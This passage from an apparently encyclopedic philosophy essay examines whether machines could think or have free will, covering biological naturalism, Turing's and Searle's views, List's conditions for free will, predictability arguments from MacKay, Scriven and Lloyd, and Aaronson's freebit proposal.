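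This is close to Searle's argument of 1990, and the same reply applies. People decided to call two ranges of voltage 0 and 1, but a memory cell in a chip settles into one range or the other whether or not anyone has named them. Lerchner attacks the view that experience comes from what he calls "abstract causal topology", but a pattern of causes does not need a mapmaker. He may still be right that the pattern is not enough for experience, but his point about the mapmaker does not establish it.

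The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose a middle position called biological computationalism, according to Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), a summary of their paper. They accept that the brain computes, but think its computation cannot be separated from its material. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, the brain combines separate events with continuous changes in a fluid, and saves energy by processing information at many interdependent scales. A programmer can describe what a laptop is doing without mentioning electrons. If Milinkovic and Aru are right, no comparable description of the brain's computations could leave out the biology.

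*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) welcomes the idea that brains compute in their own way, but asks, following the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, why consciousness should need this special material when many other things the body does, such as controlling movement, do not. The question is a good one because the neurons that control movement are just as wet as the rest and use just as much energy. Milinkovic and Aru would need to show what the material contributes to consciousness in particular.

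In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that some biological naturalists think computers cannot achieve some crucial function or behaviour, while others think the material itself matters. He finds neither view entirely compelling. Engineers could disprove the first by building a computer with the missing function. The second cannot be tested this way, but Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons counts against it.

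That argument is probably the best one for computational functionalism. Put more simply, suppose that experience depended on some feature of neurons that made no difference to how they affect one another. People without that feature would say and believe exactly the same things about their experiences, so nothing they said could be evidence that it mattered. The best argument against functionalism is that it goes far beyond the evidence. Everything we know to be conscious is alive, and a brain's work is intertwined with keeping a body alive. We have only this one kind of example, so assuming that only the pattern of interactions matters means guessing which of its features are important.

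The opposite guess is not much safer, because living things share many features. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, sympathises with Seth's approach but objects that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and questions whether anyone can convincingly limit what a conscious thing could be made of.

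Nearly all of this recent dispute is about consciousness. Someone who accepts Seth's article could still hold that a simulated brain understands Chinese, if understanding means grasping how things are connected and using that knowledge.

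## Free will as an objection to thinking machines

The objection from free will is older than the biological dispute over what a mind has to be made of, and it would apply even to a machine built from living cells, if somebody had programmed it. Turing raised it against his own proposal in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), where he said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, whereas the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined".

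1. People act freely.
2. A programmed machine's earlier states and its inputs determine everything it does.
3. Nothing acts freely if earlier states and inputs determine everything it does.
4. So no programmed machine acts freely.
5. So no programmed machine can do what a person does, or be what a person is.

Step 5 makes two claims, and each needs a further premise. The claim about what a machine can do needs the premise that freedom shows in behaviour. Suppose a waiter offers a woman tea or coffee and she freely asks for tea. A machine whose program left it no alternative could say the same words at the same moment. Its lack of freedom stops it from matching her only if an observer could tell free choices from determined ones.

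To work against strong AI, the free will objection requires that freedom is essential to having a mind, or to some part of it, such as understanding. That could be true even if nobody could tell free behaviour from unfree behaviour. So the objection might succeed against strong AI even if it fails against the idea that a Turing machine could reproduce human behaviour.

### Who rejects which premise

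Compatibilists reject the third premise. They think an action can be free even if it was determined, as long as it came about in the right way. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done while sleepwalking. They do so without asking whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or had chosen his own character. In a survey of professional philosophers that List cites, almost 60% called themselves compatibilists.

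Compatibilists disagree about whether a free agent must be able to act differently. When the Church told Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he is supposed to have answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett held that Luther could not have chosen differently but still chose freely, because the decision was his own. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning values he was not prepared to give up.

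Libertarians about free will accept the third premise. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before a woman was born together fix what she does today. She controls neither, so it is hard to see how she controls what follows from them. In *Free Will and Randomness*, Calude and Poznanović (2014) put this in terms of options. A free choice needs at least two, and in a deterministic world there is only ever one, although the agent may not know it. Since libertarians believe people choose freely, they conclude that some human choices are not determined.

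Free-will sceptics also accept the third premise but reject the first. They think everything people do follows from a physical system obeying the laws of nature, so nobody has the freedom the machine is supposed to lack.

Therefore, only a libertarian can use the argument as it stands. A compatibilist may still doubt that a particular machine is free, but needs a reason other than determinism. Even the libertarian has trouble with the second premise, because a programmer can always connect the computer to a source of randomness.

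### Why chance does not give control

If radioactive decay is random, a program that takes input from a piece of radium is not determined, but hardly anyone would say that the radium makes it free. Calude and Poznanović quote several explanations of why randomness does not give freedom, including one by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. He argues that if a person's choice is an accident, only chance kept them from choosing otherwise, and it would be irrational to hold them responsible.

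If a juror votes to convict only if a certain atom decays within the next minute, his vote is undetermined, but he has less control over it than a juror whose view of the evidence determines his vote. Proudfoot makes the same point about a computer with a roulette wheel, which could have acted differently only in the sense that the wheel might have stopped somewhere else. The same is true of an undetermined event in a brain, so libertarians have to explain what people have besides chance.

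Calude and Poznanović reply that chance need not exclude control. They call their account "Valerian", after the poet Paul Valéry's remark that inventing takes two, one to make up combinations and one to choose. In some accounts of this type, chance supplies the options and the agent picks one for a reason. For example, a man planning a holiday happens to think of Lisbon and Oslo, and picks Lisbon because he hates the cold. Many human decisions probably work like this.

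Programs can also generate options at random and choose among them by a rule. In 1950 Turing recommended random search for problems such as finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The computer tries numbers at random, and a fixed rule rejects every one except 81. If this combination of chance and judgement is enough for freedom, then freedom can't be what separates people from machines.

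Calude and Poznanović also argue that randomness is only a theoretical concept and never causes an action. This does not seem to help, because an agent does not control which of two things happens if nothing about the agent settles it, whether or not we call the event random.

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum (2022) give another reason to doubt that free will depends on chance. In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, they compare a machine that makes random choices with a deterministic twin that uses a pseudo-random generator, which turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. They argue that if the first machine has free will, so does its twin. A libertarian can consistently reply that the twin is unfree because the seed fixes everything it does, but then watching the two machines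 would not reveal which one is free.

### Turing's two ways out

Turing saw two ways to reconcile human free will with a machine whose behaviour is determined. The feeling of free will might be an illusion, or people might really have free will but nobody can tell from their behaviour. In the second case, even a perfect imitation of a man would be "a mere sham". Turing did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

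Turing could answer the claim about behaviour without deciding between the alternatives, because on either one a machine that imitates a brain only has to look as if it has free will. He suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but added that even this was unnecessary, since machines can be designed to seem random to anyone who doesn't know how they work. If the second alternative is right, however, the objector is right about what lies behind the behaviour, and Turing concedes this by calling the machine a "sham".

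His list leaves out the possibility that free will is real and has observable effects. Someone who believes this has to say what those effects would be. Unpredictability isn't enough, since a roulette wheel is also unpredictable. Giving sensible reasons for one's choices isn't enough either, since language models also do that.

Eddington made a more definite proposal in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), where he suggested that the mind might "tamper with the odds on atomic behaviour" in the brain. According to Proudfoot, Turing borrowed this book from his school library for nearly three months in all. In an early unpublished note called "Nature of Spirit", Turing wrote that people have a will that determines what atoms do in a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect.

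If a will could shift quantum probabilities, a brain simulation that used the ordinary probabilities would go wrong wherever a shift occurred. Physicists could in principle look for such shifts, but nobody has found one. Eddington admitted to "some degree of supernaturalism", and Proudfoot finds no serious appeal to spirits in Turing's later work.

### Jefferson, Lovelace and originating something

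In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture called "No mind for mechanical man". Proudfoot describes the public argument that followed. Jefferson granted that reflexes and determinism explain much of what a nervous system does, but thought there was "a fringe left over in which free will may act", and that this fringe grew as nervous systems became more complex. He said a machine solves only the problems people give it, by a method its operator arranged beforehand. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it.

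Turing told a newspaper that once a computer had mastered the rules of a game, it would "think out its own moves". This alarmed the priest Illtyd Trethowan, who wrote to *The Times* that people should ask how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions.

Jefferson's fringe of indeterminacy is doubtful, because complexity makes a nervous system harder to predict but does not show that anything in it is undetermined. Turing's program of 1,000 units was completely determined, yet it was unpredictable to anyone who saw only its replies. The complaint that a machine's methods are prearranged is more serious. Ada Lovelace made a similar one in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

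Turing thought this was a fair description of how people used computers in 1951, since a mathematician normally planned the whole calculation in advance. He accepted that a machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he denied that it can do only what we *know how* to order, because we can give orders without knowing what they will lead to. For example, a mediocre chess player can write a program that beats her, even though she ordered every step it takes. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

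In 1950 Turing proposed surprise as a test and reported that machines often surprised him, partly because he hurriedly and carelessly worked out what they would do. He expected critics to reply that the machine deserved no credit for the surprise. They would be right when the surprise comes from careless calculation, since a shopkeeper who adds up badly may be surprised by his till even though the till has originated nothing.

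Learning machines are a better example. In 1947 Turing imagined a computer that had changed its own instructions beyond recognition and was still doing worthwhile calculations. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his teacher but added much more through his own work. A good teacher is pleased by such a pupil's discoveries and doesn't take credit for them.

The programmer still wrote the rule by which the machine learns, but the pupil did not design his own brain either, and other people chose most of his lessons. If having outside causes rules out originating anything, the pupil originates nothing, unless some of his choices are undetermined. Lovelace's objection then becomes the general argument that determined things cannot be free, which is not specific to machines.

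### Proudfoot's reading of Turing

Copeland takes Turing to mean that a deterministic machine could convincingly imitate a partly random brain, so the machine would only appear to have free will. Proudfoot thinks Turing's remarks go further and suggest a new form of compatibilism. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" because it depends partly on the observer, and Proudfoot argues that he treated free will the same way.

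Philosophers now call such concepts response-dependent. Colour is the usual example. On one theory, a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. It can be red even though none of its particles is. Proudfoot constructs a similar account of freedom for machines from Turing's remarks about education:

*A machine is the ultimate origin of its actions if, in the actual world, it appears to be so to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience.*

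Turing wanted this teacher to be a competent schoolmaster who was "forbidden any detailed knowledge of the inner workings of the machine". On this account, a machine could be free even though it was determined, and its freedom would be as real as the tomato's redness.

This is an ingenious interpretation of Turing, but it is hard to reconcile with his two ways out. If being free consisted partly in appearing free, people could not have a free will that was undetectable in their behaviour, yet Turing took that possibility seriously. The account is also odd in itself because it excludes the best-informed observers, those who know how the machine works, whereas for colours we exclude observers who see badly.

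Proudfoot uses the same idea to object to computationalism, specifically to Chalmers's thesis that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind.

1. Whether something thinks depends partly on how normal observers would respond to it.
2. So nothing that goes on inside it is enough, by itself, to make it think.
3. Computational structure is something that goes on inside it.
4. So computational structure is not enough for thinking, or for having a mind.

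Proudfoot thinks one can argue similarly from free will, if free will is essential to a mind, and concludes that for Turing "the brain is computational, but not the mind".

The argument is valid, but it doesn't support doubts about whether machines can think. Brain chemistry is also internal, so by the same reasoning it isn't enough for thinking either, and a computer that drew the right response from observers would count as thinking. The argument also doesn't affect the claim that computations in the brain explain what people can do. Its first premise needs more support than the fact that Turing believed it. A castaway whom nobody ever meets still thinks. Proudfoot could say that normal observers *would* respond to him in the right way, but that raises the question of what about him they would be responding to.

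### Whether understanding needs freedom

Searle did not mention free will in the Chinese room argument, but in *Rationality in Action* (2001) he made freedom a condition of acting rationally. He wrote that we do not normally experience our deliberations as having "causally sufficient conditions" (quoted in *Searle's Rationality in Action*, 2014), and he called this "the gap". A woman deciding how to vote may have excellent reasons for choosing one party, but she does not feel compelled by them and still has to decide. An addict in the grip of a craving has no such gap. According to a review of his later book *Freedom and Neurobiology* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Searle found gaps between the reasons and the decision, between the decision and the start of the action, and between starting a long action and carrying it through.

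Searle (2007) wrote that we cannot make rational decisions "except on the presupposition of free will". Someone who merely waits to see which party she votes for has not decided anything. He also thought reasoning is rational only if it could have gone wrong. One can turn this view into an argument about machines.

1. To reason is to accept a conclusion because of the reasons for it, when one could have failed to.
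2. That is possible only if one's reasons and other earlier states do not fix what one concludes.
3. In a program, the present state and the input fix the next state.
4. So a program cannot reason, and presumably cannot understand.

One weakness is that people may have to presuppose something false. The woman in the polling booth has to treat both parties as open to her, but that does not show that her brain could produce either choice. Searle believed that if she is free, the state of her whole brain at one moment is not enough to determine its state at the next. Freeman notes in *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?* that Searle admitted he had not solved the problem of free will and claimed only to have stated it better. Not feeling a cause is also poor evidence that there isn't one, since the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the far right did not feel that the position influenced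 them.

The argument is weaker still when it comes to understanding. Searle contrasted deciding with perceiving, because people who look straight at an object in good light do not choose what they see. Understanding seems to be like perceiving in this respect. An English speaker who hears "The kettle is boiling" cannot choose to hear it as noise, and somebody who follows a proof cannot choose to find the last step puzzling. If people can understand a sentence without any gap, the lack of one in a computer is no reason to deny that it understands, so the free will objection does not support the Chinese room argument.

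In *What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1992), the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued directly from freedom that people are not automata. Without some refinements, his argument is roughly as follows.

1. If determinism is true, nobody has power over anything that happens.
2. If it is false and some events simply happen by chance, nobody has power over those events either.
3. People are morally responsible for some things, so they must have power over them.
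4. So people must sometimes cause their actions in a special way, as persons, and not through a chain of earlier events or through chance.
5. An automaton cannot cause anything in this way.
6. So people are not automata.

Philosophers call the special relation in step 4 agent causation. The argument has the merit of addressing the chance objection, but compatibilists will reject its first step and sceptics its third. A libertarian who accepts the first four steps still needs a reason to accept the fifth. As far as anyone can tell, a brain also consists of parts that respond to earlier events and perhaps to chance. If this does not stop a person from causing an action as a person, it is unclear why similar parts should stop an automaton.

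Turing had answered a related argument in 1950, that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and God has given souls only to people. He replied that this seemed to restrict God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit. Believers in agent causation have the same difficulty ruling out machines. Even if Bringsjord is right about what people are, a computer could still do what they do, unless the actions people cause in this special way look different from other actions.

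### A determined robot that believes it is free

Searle's gap would be a weaker objection to thinking machines if a fully determined machine could have one. Blum and Blum (2022) describe such a machine in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*. They argue that a robot in a deterministic world, such as the Game of Life (a grid of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule), could "rightly and firmly" believe in its own free will.

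The robot's brain has many specialised processors working at once. At each clock tick, every processor submits a small piece of information to a competition. The winner enters a tiny short-term memory, which immediately broadcasts it to all the processors. Blum and Blum count the broadcast pieces as the robot's conscious thoughts and everything else the processors do as unconscious.

Suppose the robot has to move in a game of chess. One processor's question, "Which move should I make?", is broadcast to the others. They suggest moves, work out what would follow from them and submit the results. Until they finish, the robot is considering several moves and has no information about which it will choose. It can find out only by doing the calculation, which takes time. Afterwards it can report the parts of the process that were broadcast but not the rest, so some of its decisions will seem to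 have come from nowhere.

A system like this would describe its own deliberation much as Searle describes ours. It would report reasons and a decision, but nothing between them that made the decision inevitable. So people could have the same experience even if their brains were deterministic.

Blum and Blum also distinguish the robot's own decisions from ones that somebody imposes on it. If the robot takes a risk because it has weighed a threat of pain, the decision is still its own. But if an engineer added a processor whose submissions always win the competition, an outside operator could use it to seize control, and the robot's decisions would no longer be autonomous. This is the distinction compatibilists want, since it holds even though the robots with and without the added processor are equally determined.

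It is less clear that the robot's belief is right. Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has, and define the *exercise* of free will as choosing the option that one believes to be best. By these definitions, the robot is right if it believes that it exercises free will, but wrong if it believes that it has free will. A libertarian will say that people believe they can do more than choose what seems best to them. Blum and Blum also admit in their longer paper that their definitions do not prove that such a machine is conscious in the usual sense. Their robot example explains why something would *say* that its choices were open, which is enough to weaken Searle's evidence, but it may not explain what deliberation feels like.

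### Whether present AI systems have free will

List sets weaker conditions for free will than Searle does and is willing to attribute it to some machines. He says that something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, one that pursues goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And its beliefs, desires and similar states must make the difference to what it does.

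A deterministic program seems unable to meet the second condition. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. For example, if a clock that shows only the hour reads 3 now, it may read 3 or 4 in a minute. The current reading doesn't determine which, but the wheels inside do. Similarly, the exact state of a computer may allow only one next step, while a description of the system's goals and beliefs leaves several actions open. List argues that choice belongs to this higher level, so determinism at the lower level is irrelevant to it.

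List would not call the clock free, because it is not an agent. But the clock shows that the openness comes from what the description leaves out. Here it leaves out the wheels, so it permits two outcomes. This will not satisfy a libertarian who wants to know whether the agent could have done otherwise in exactly the state it was in. List replies that a person's ability to choose isn't visible in the physics of her neurons either, and that economists, historians and courts can't explain what people do without assuming that people choose.

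His third condition is easier to test. A committee member's intention to vote yes causes her arm to go up, because her arm would have stayed down without the intention and would still have gone up with the same intention but slightly different neural activity. Researchers can look for such patterns in programs. When they altered a language model's internal representation of an Othello board, for example, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

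List adds that we should attribute free will only when treating a system as an agent explains its behavior clearly better than any alternative, so that we don't find free will everywhere. A thermostat fails this test, and he thinks a chess computer does too, since it can be described as a function from each position to the next. But nobody can use that function to explain a strong program's moves without an enormous calculation. A commentator instead explains a move by saying that the program gave up a pawn to attack the king. It is hard to see why that explanation should count for less than the same kind of explanation of a chatbot's behavior.

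Unlike List, the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela claims that some current systems have free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied the three conditions in 2025 to two AI agents built on language models and found that both met them. The agents were Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary military drone. The Debrief quotes him as saying that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand such agents and predict their behaviour.

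Martela calls this "functional" free will. List would drop the adjective because it suggests that there is some better, physical kind, but it does make clear what the claim leaves out. Both accounts answer the objection that a determined machine cannot choose, but neither List's conditions nor Martela's conclusion implies that the machine is conscious or morally responsible, and List says explicitly that it might be neither.

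*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that language models do not have free will. A model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, for example 70% for "tea" and 30% for "coffee", and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The paper argues that this random draw is not a choice, because the model does not endorse the result or commit to it. It makes the same argument about systems that generate several lines of reasoning and keep the most common answer.

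The point about randomness is correct, for the same reason as in the case of the juror and his atom. But one can switch the randomness off and always take the most probable word, and the model will still compare options and give reasons. If it makes choices at all, it makes them in the calculation that produces the probabilities. The paper's better evidence is that a model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without trying to reconcile the two. People do this as well, but we can ask them to answer for it, and they often change their behaviour afterwards. We can test whether a machine does so, and a later model might do better. The paper's remaining reason is that a model's words have meaning only for its users. This is Searle's view again, and the argument will not persuade those who reject that view.

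Other critics think that List leaves out consciousness too quickly. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology, cites experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. Emotions such as guilt, pride and regret also seemed to affect the judgement. These results don't settle whether a robot has free will, but they suggest that List's conditions may leave out part of the ordinary understanding of free will, which he says they capture. The results would matter even more on Proudfoot's account, in which being free depends on how normal observers respond. A robot that those observers took to be unconscious would then not be free, however well it chose.

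## Whether a machine could predict a free choice

If a computer tells a woman that she will order tea, she can order coffee to prove it wrong. Some people conclude that no machine could simulate her, because she could defy any prediction it made. This version of the free will objection at least concerns an observable ability that people have and machines supposedly lack.

### A machine that defies predictions

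A simple machine can falsify any prediction announced to it. Its tape holds the prediction, written as 1 for tea or 0 for coffee. The machine reads the digit, prints the other one and stops. If the prediction is *b*, the output is 1 − *b*. Neither digit satisfies *b* = 1 − *b*, so every announced prediction is wrong. Yet the machine's table has only two lines, and anyone who reads it can work out what the machine will do. The ability to falsify announced predictions is therefore not evidence that a system is uncomputable.

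A more powerful predictor would do no better. Even one that could solve the halting problem would have to announce 0 or 1, and it would be wrong either way.

The predictor can succeed by keeping its real prediction secret. It might seal a slip of paper marked 0 in an envelope before announcing 1. The machine then prints 0, which matches the slip. A simulation of the woman can also succeed, because it has to do what she would do given the same inputs, including the announcement. When told "You will order tea", a good simulation orders coffee, and so does she. If she is determined to defy predictions, nobody can correctly tell her what she will order, but this doesn't prevent anyone from simulating her.

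A predictor can sometimes be right by announcing a probability. Suppose it announces a probability *p* that the machine will print 1, and the machine then prints 1 with probability 1 − *p*. The announcement *p* = ½ is correct, though not very useful. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon argued similarly that if voters' reaction to a published election forecast varies smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after they have reacted. A machine that reacts abruptly can defeat this strategy by always printing 1 if *p* is below ½ and always printing 0 otherwise.

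### MacKay and Scriven

The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay developed a subtler argument based on announced predictions. He did not object to treating people as mechanisms, and in *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960) he discussed studying the brain in the same way as the heart or the kidneys. For the sake of argument, he supposed that a man's brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that an observer can work out its future states.

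1. What the man believes makes a difference to the state of his brain.
2. So if he came to believe the observer's complete description of his brain's next state, his brain would change and the description would be wrong.
3. The observer could revise the description to allow for this change. But it would then be accurate only if the man believed it, so he would not be mistaken if he rejected it.
4. So there is no complete description that he would be right to accept and wrong to reject.

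MacKay called this logical indeterminacy. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, asks whether the openness of a choice lies in the world, in our knowledge or in logic. MacKay thought it lay in logic, and that the choice was open *for the man making it* even if the observer already knew the outcome.

Critics can reply that if the observer secretly writes "He will vote yes" and the man does vote yes, the sentence was true all along. The man could not have used it as a guide, but that does not show that his choice was undetermined. MacKay's argument concerns complete descriptions of a brain, but most predictions of actions are much less detailed. If you tell a devoted father that he will feed his children tonight, you change his brain slightly, but he still feeds them. Finally, a robot that stores its beliefs in memory is in the same position as the man, so the argument does not distinguish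 people from machines.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven tried to extend the argument to secret predictions. He imagined a man whose strongest wish is to be unpredictable and who has the same data, laws and computing power as the predictor. The man can repeat the predictor's calculation, discover the secret prediction and do the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that the predictor and the man could both finish their calculations. To predict what the man will do, the predictor has to work through any calculating he does, while the man has to work through the predictor's calculation. If the man must act after a million steps and the predictor has time for ten million, the predictor can work out what the man will do when he runs out of time. If the man has more time than the predictor, he can work out the prediction and act against it.

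Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, similarly points out that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. She can prove afterwards that she predicted his choice by opening a sealed envelope containing the prediction, or by releasing the key to an encrypted message that contains it. Aaronson thinks that reliable predictions of this kind would probably change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing them in advance would.

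### Lloyd's theorems about decisions

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) proved general results about how much calculation it takes to predict a decision. He assumes that anything that makes decisions obeys the laws of physics, and that a Turing machine can in principle simulate those laws, with a source of random numbers if necessary. He considers yes-or-no questions, and gives every decider and every question a number. A decider may answer yes, answer no or go on thinking for ever.

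His first result is that no program can predict, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will reach a decision and what that decision will be. This follows from the halting problem. But the result has little practical importance, because nobody deliberates forever.

Lloyd therefore adds a deadline of *T* steps and counts a failure to decide by then as a no. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by the deadline has to fight. One can now predict the decision by simulating the decider for *T* steps, but Lloyd proves that no general method can always make the prediction within *T* steps.

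1. Suppose that a program *P* can predict every decider's answer to every question within the deadline.
2. Use *P* to build a decider, *g*. When *g* receives a decider's number, it works out how that decider would answer if its question were its own number. It then gives the opposite answer.
3. Leaving aside the tiny amount of time it takes to reverse an answer, *g* meets the deadline too.
4. Now give *g* its own number. It answers yes if and only if it answers no.
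5. This is impossible, so there is no such program as *P*.

In effect, *g* is the machine that prints the opposite digit, with a predictor built in. A slower predictor avoids the contradiction because *g* would then miss the deadline.

Lloyd applies the same reasoning to deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves, and concludes that such a decider cannot answer every question about its own future decisions. If its decisions have a deadline, answering such questions must sometimes take longer than deciding.

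The proof shows only that every general method is *sometimes* this slow. Lloyd makes the stronger claim that anyone who wants to know a decision has to put in at least as much effort as the decider. A machine that counts to a billion and then always outputs yes is a counterexample, because you can predict its answer without counting. Another is Lloyd's own orders at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

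The theorem also measures time in steps rather than seconds. A computer that needed ten times as many steps as a brain would still finish first if it performed each step a thousand times faster.

Lloyd assumes that a Turing machine can simulate the decider, so his results cannot be evidence that people are uncomputable. Like Blum and Blum's chess robot, the results help explain why a computable being that cannot foresee its own decisions might feel free.

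Lloyd turns this into a test that a decider gives itself:

1. Do I make decisions?
2. Do I make them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anything that truthfully answers yes, yes, yes and no will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass because it allocates memory among programs, including itself, and has to run its procedures to find out what they will decide. He stresses that passing does not require consciousness, and that a toy built to give the four right answers would prove nothing. People who believe no computer could simulate their reasoning would answer no to the second question and fail the test, despite firmly believing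 that they have free will.

### Aaronson's proposal

Lloyd's theorems do not rule out prediction by a machine with enough computing power. Aaronson asks whether the laws of physics might prevent any predictor, however powerful, from getting the information it needs.

Aaronson is interested in what he calls Knightian freedom, after the economist Frank Knight. A system has it if no outside observer could give even accurate *probabilities* for what it will do. For example, a program might crash whenever a certain number is 3456. If a random generator picks the number from 10,000 possibilities, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000. If a user types the number, the programmer cannot give a probability, because 3456 may be the only number this user cares about. A radioactive atom lacks Knightian freedom, since physicists know its chance of decaying in the next minute. Aaronson agrees that this kind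 of randomness would not make anyone free.

The physical obstacle he has in mind comes from quantum mechanics. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a combination of two states, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 or 1 and destroys the combination, so one measurement cannot reveal α and β. Making copies to measure would solve the problem, but nobody can copy an unknown qubit. A device that turned |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩ would act on each part of the combination separately and produce

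α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two independent copies would instead be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is 0. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem.

Aaronson speculates that some qubits, which he calls freebits, survive from the early universe in states to which nobody could assign probabilities. A photon carrying one might enter a brain and disturb a few molecules near a nerve cell's sodium channel. The cell might then fire when it otherwise would not have, and the effect might grow until it changed a decision. To predict the decision, an observer would have to know the photon's state, but measuring the photon could change that state. Aaronson is sceptical of the idea himself. He claims only that known physics does not rule it out and that scientists could test it.

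A woman's choice may not seem to be her own if it depends on a photon left over from the Big Bang. Aaronson borrows an answer from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so one could say that her choice today explains the photon's earlier state, rather than the reverse. Aaronson allows this only for microscopic facts that nobody could have recorded without disturbing them, so her choice cannot affect whether a dinosaur once kicked a stone. The answer is consistent, but the equations fit the ordinary description, in which the photon helps to explain the choice, equally well, so they give no reason to prefer the description that makes her free.

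### How the proposal could fail

Several discoveries would count against freebits.

- Scientists might learn to give accurate probabilities for everything a person does, as they can for atoms.
- Microscopic events might take too long to affect decisions. Aaronson would accept a delay of ten seconds but not of a year.
- The same events might leave other visible traces, which a predictor could read without touching the brain.
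- All the relevant qubits might come from sources that an observer could measure harmlessly. If a photon came from a laser in the next room, for example, the predictor could study the laser.

The last condition looks hardest to meet. Aaronson's best candidates are photons of the cosmic microwave background, which have crossed space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But a reader of his blog post about the essay objected that the hot gas that released them is well understood, so it plays the same role as the laser. Aaronson had worried about this too, and replied that if closer study confirmed it, these photons could not carry freebits. He also admits that someone shielded from the radiation deep in a mine would seem to lose their freedom until they came up.

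Current predictions of human choices are far too weak to refute him. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, at least four seconds ahead, and were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson once wrote a program that was right about 70% of the time without brain scans. Users typed G or H in any order, and the program predicted each key from what they had typed after similar sequences before.

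Confirming the proposal would be harder than refuting it. Another reader asked how anyone could tell a freebit from an ordinary random photon. Aaronson defines the difference by the photon's history, which an observer could not determine by examining the photon. And if researchers failed to find reliable probabilities for someone's choices, they might have overlooked an ordinary cause.

### What it would mean for copying a person

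Even if Aaronson's proposal is right, a computer could behave like a human being. He does not expect physics to have uncomputable laws, and he does not think the brain is a quantum computer. He grants that a digital mock-up of a particular person might fool that person's closest friends for decades. The proposal rules out only a copy that is sure to make the same choices as the original, or to make them with the same probabilities.

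If people could be copied exactly, a climber could make a backup of herself before a dangerous expedition. A traveller could send his description to Mars by radio to be copied there, and somebody would have to decide what to do with the original on Earth. Freebits would prevent such copying. Physicists can transfer an unknown quantum state, but doing so necessarily destroys the original, so at most they could move a person. Aaronson does not treat the strangeness of copying as evidence that it is impossible, since something can be philosophically puzzling and still be possible.

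Whether a machine could copy a mind depends on how detailed a brain scan would have to be. A copy could be made if everything relevant to memory and thought is large enough to measure without disturbing it, and the rest is ordinary noise. But if some of what matters is at the quantum scale, any scan would miss it or change it.

Aaronson considers the following objection the most serious of those aimed specifically at freebits. Suppose an AI passes Turing's test and breaks ties between equally good options by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil's movements have Knightian freedom, then so do the AI's decisions, but only until somebody unplugs the box. It seems absurd that the AI's freedom could depend on a gerbil. Aaronson replies that one can replace the gerbil with another source of noise without changing the AI's program, whereas a brain's noise may be inseparable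 from its thinking. That may be true, but it mainly explains why a brain would be hard to copy. Even if nobody could remove the noise from a person's brain, it might have nothing to do with her reasons for choosing.

### Free will defined as uncomputability

Other writers build unpredictability into the definition of free will. *The Free Will Function* (2012), by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, starts from the minimal condition that a free agent can do something nobody else could have predicted. It adds that the action must not follow inevitably from all the information available beforehand. Lloyd's lunch order fails even the first condition because his wife could predict it.

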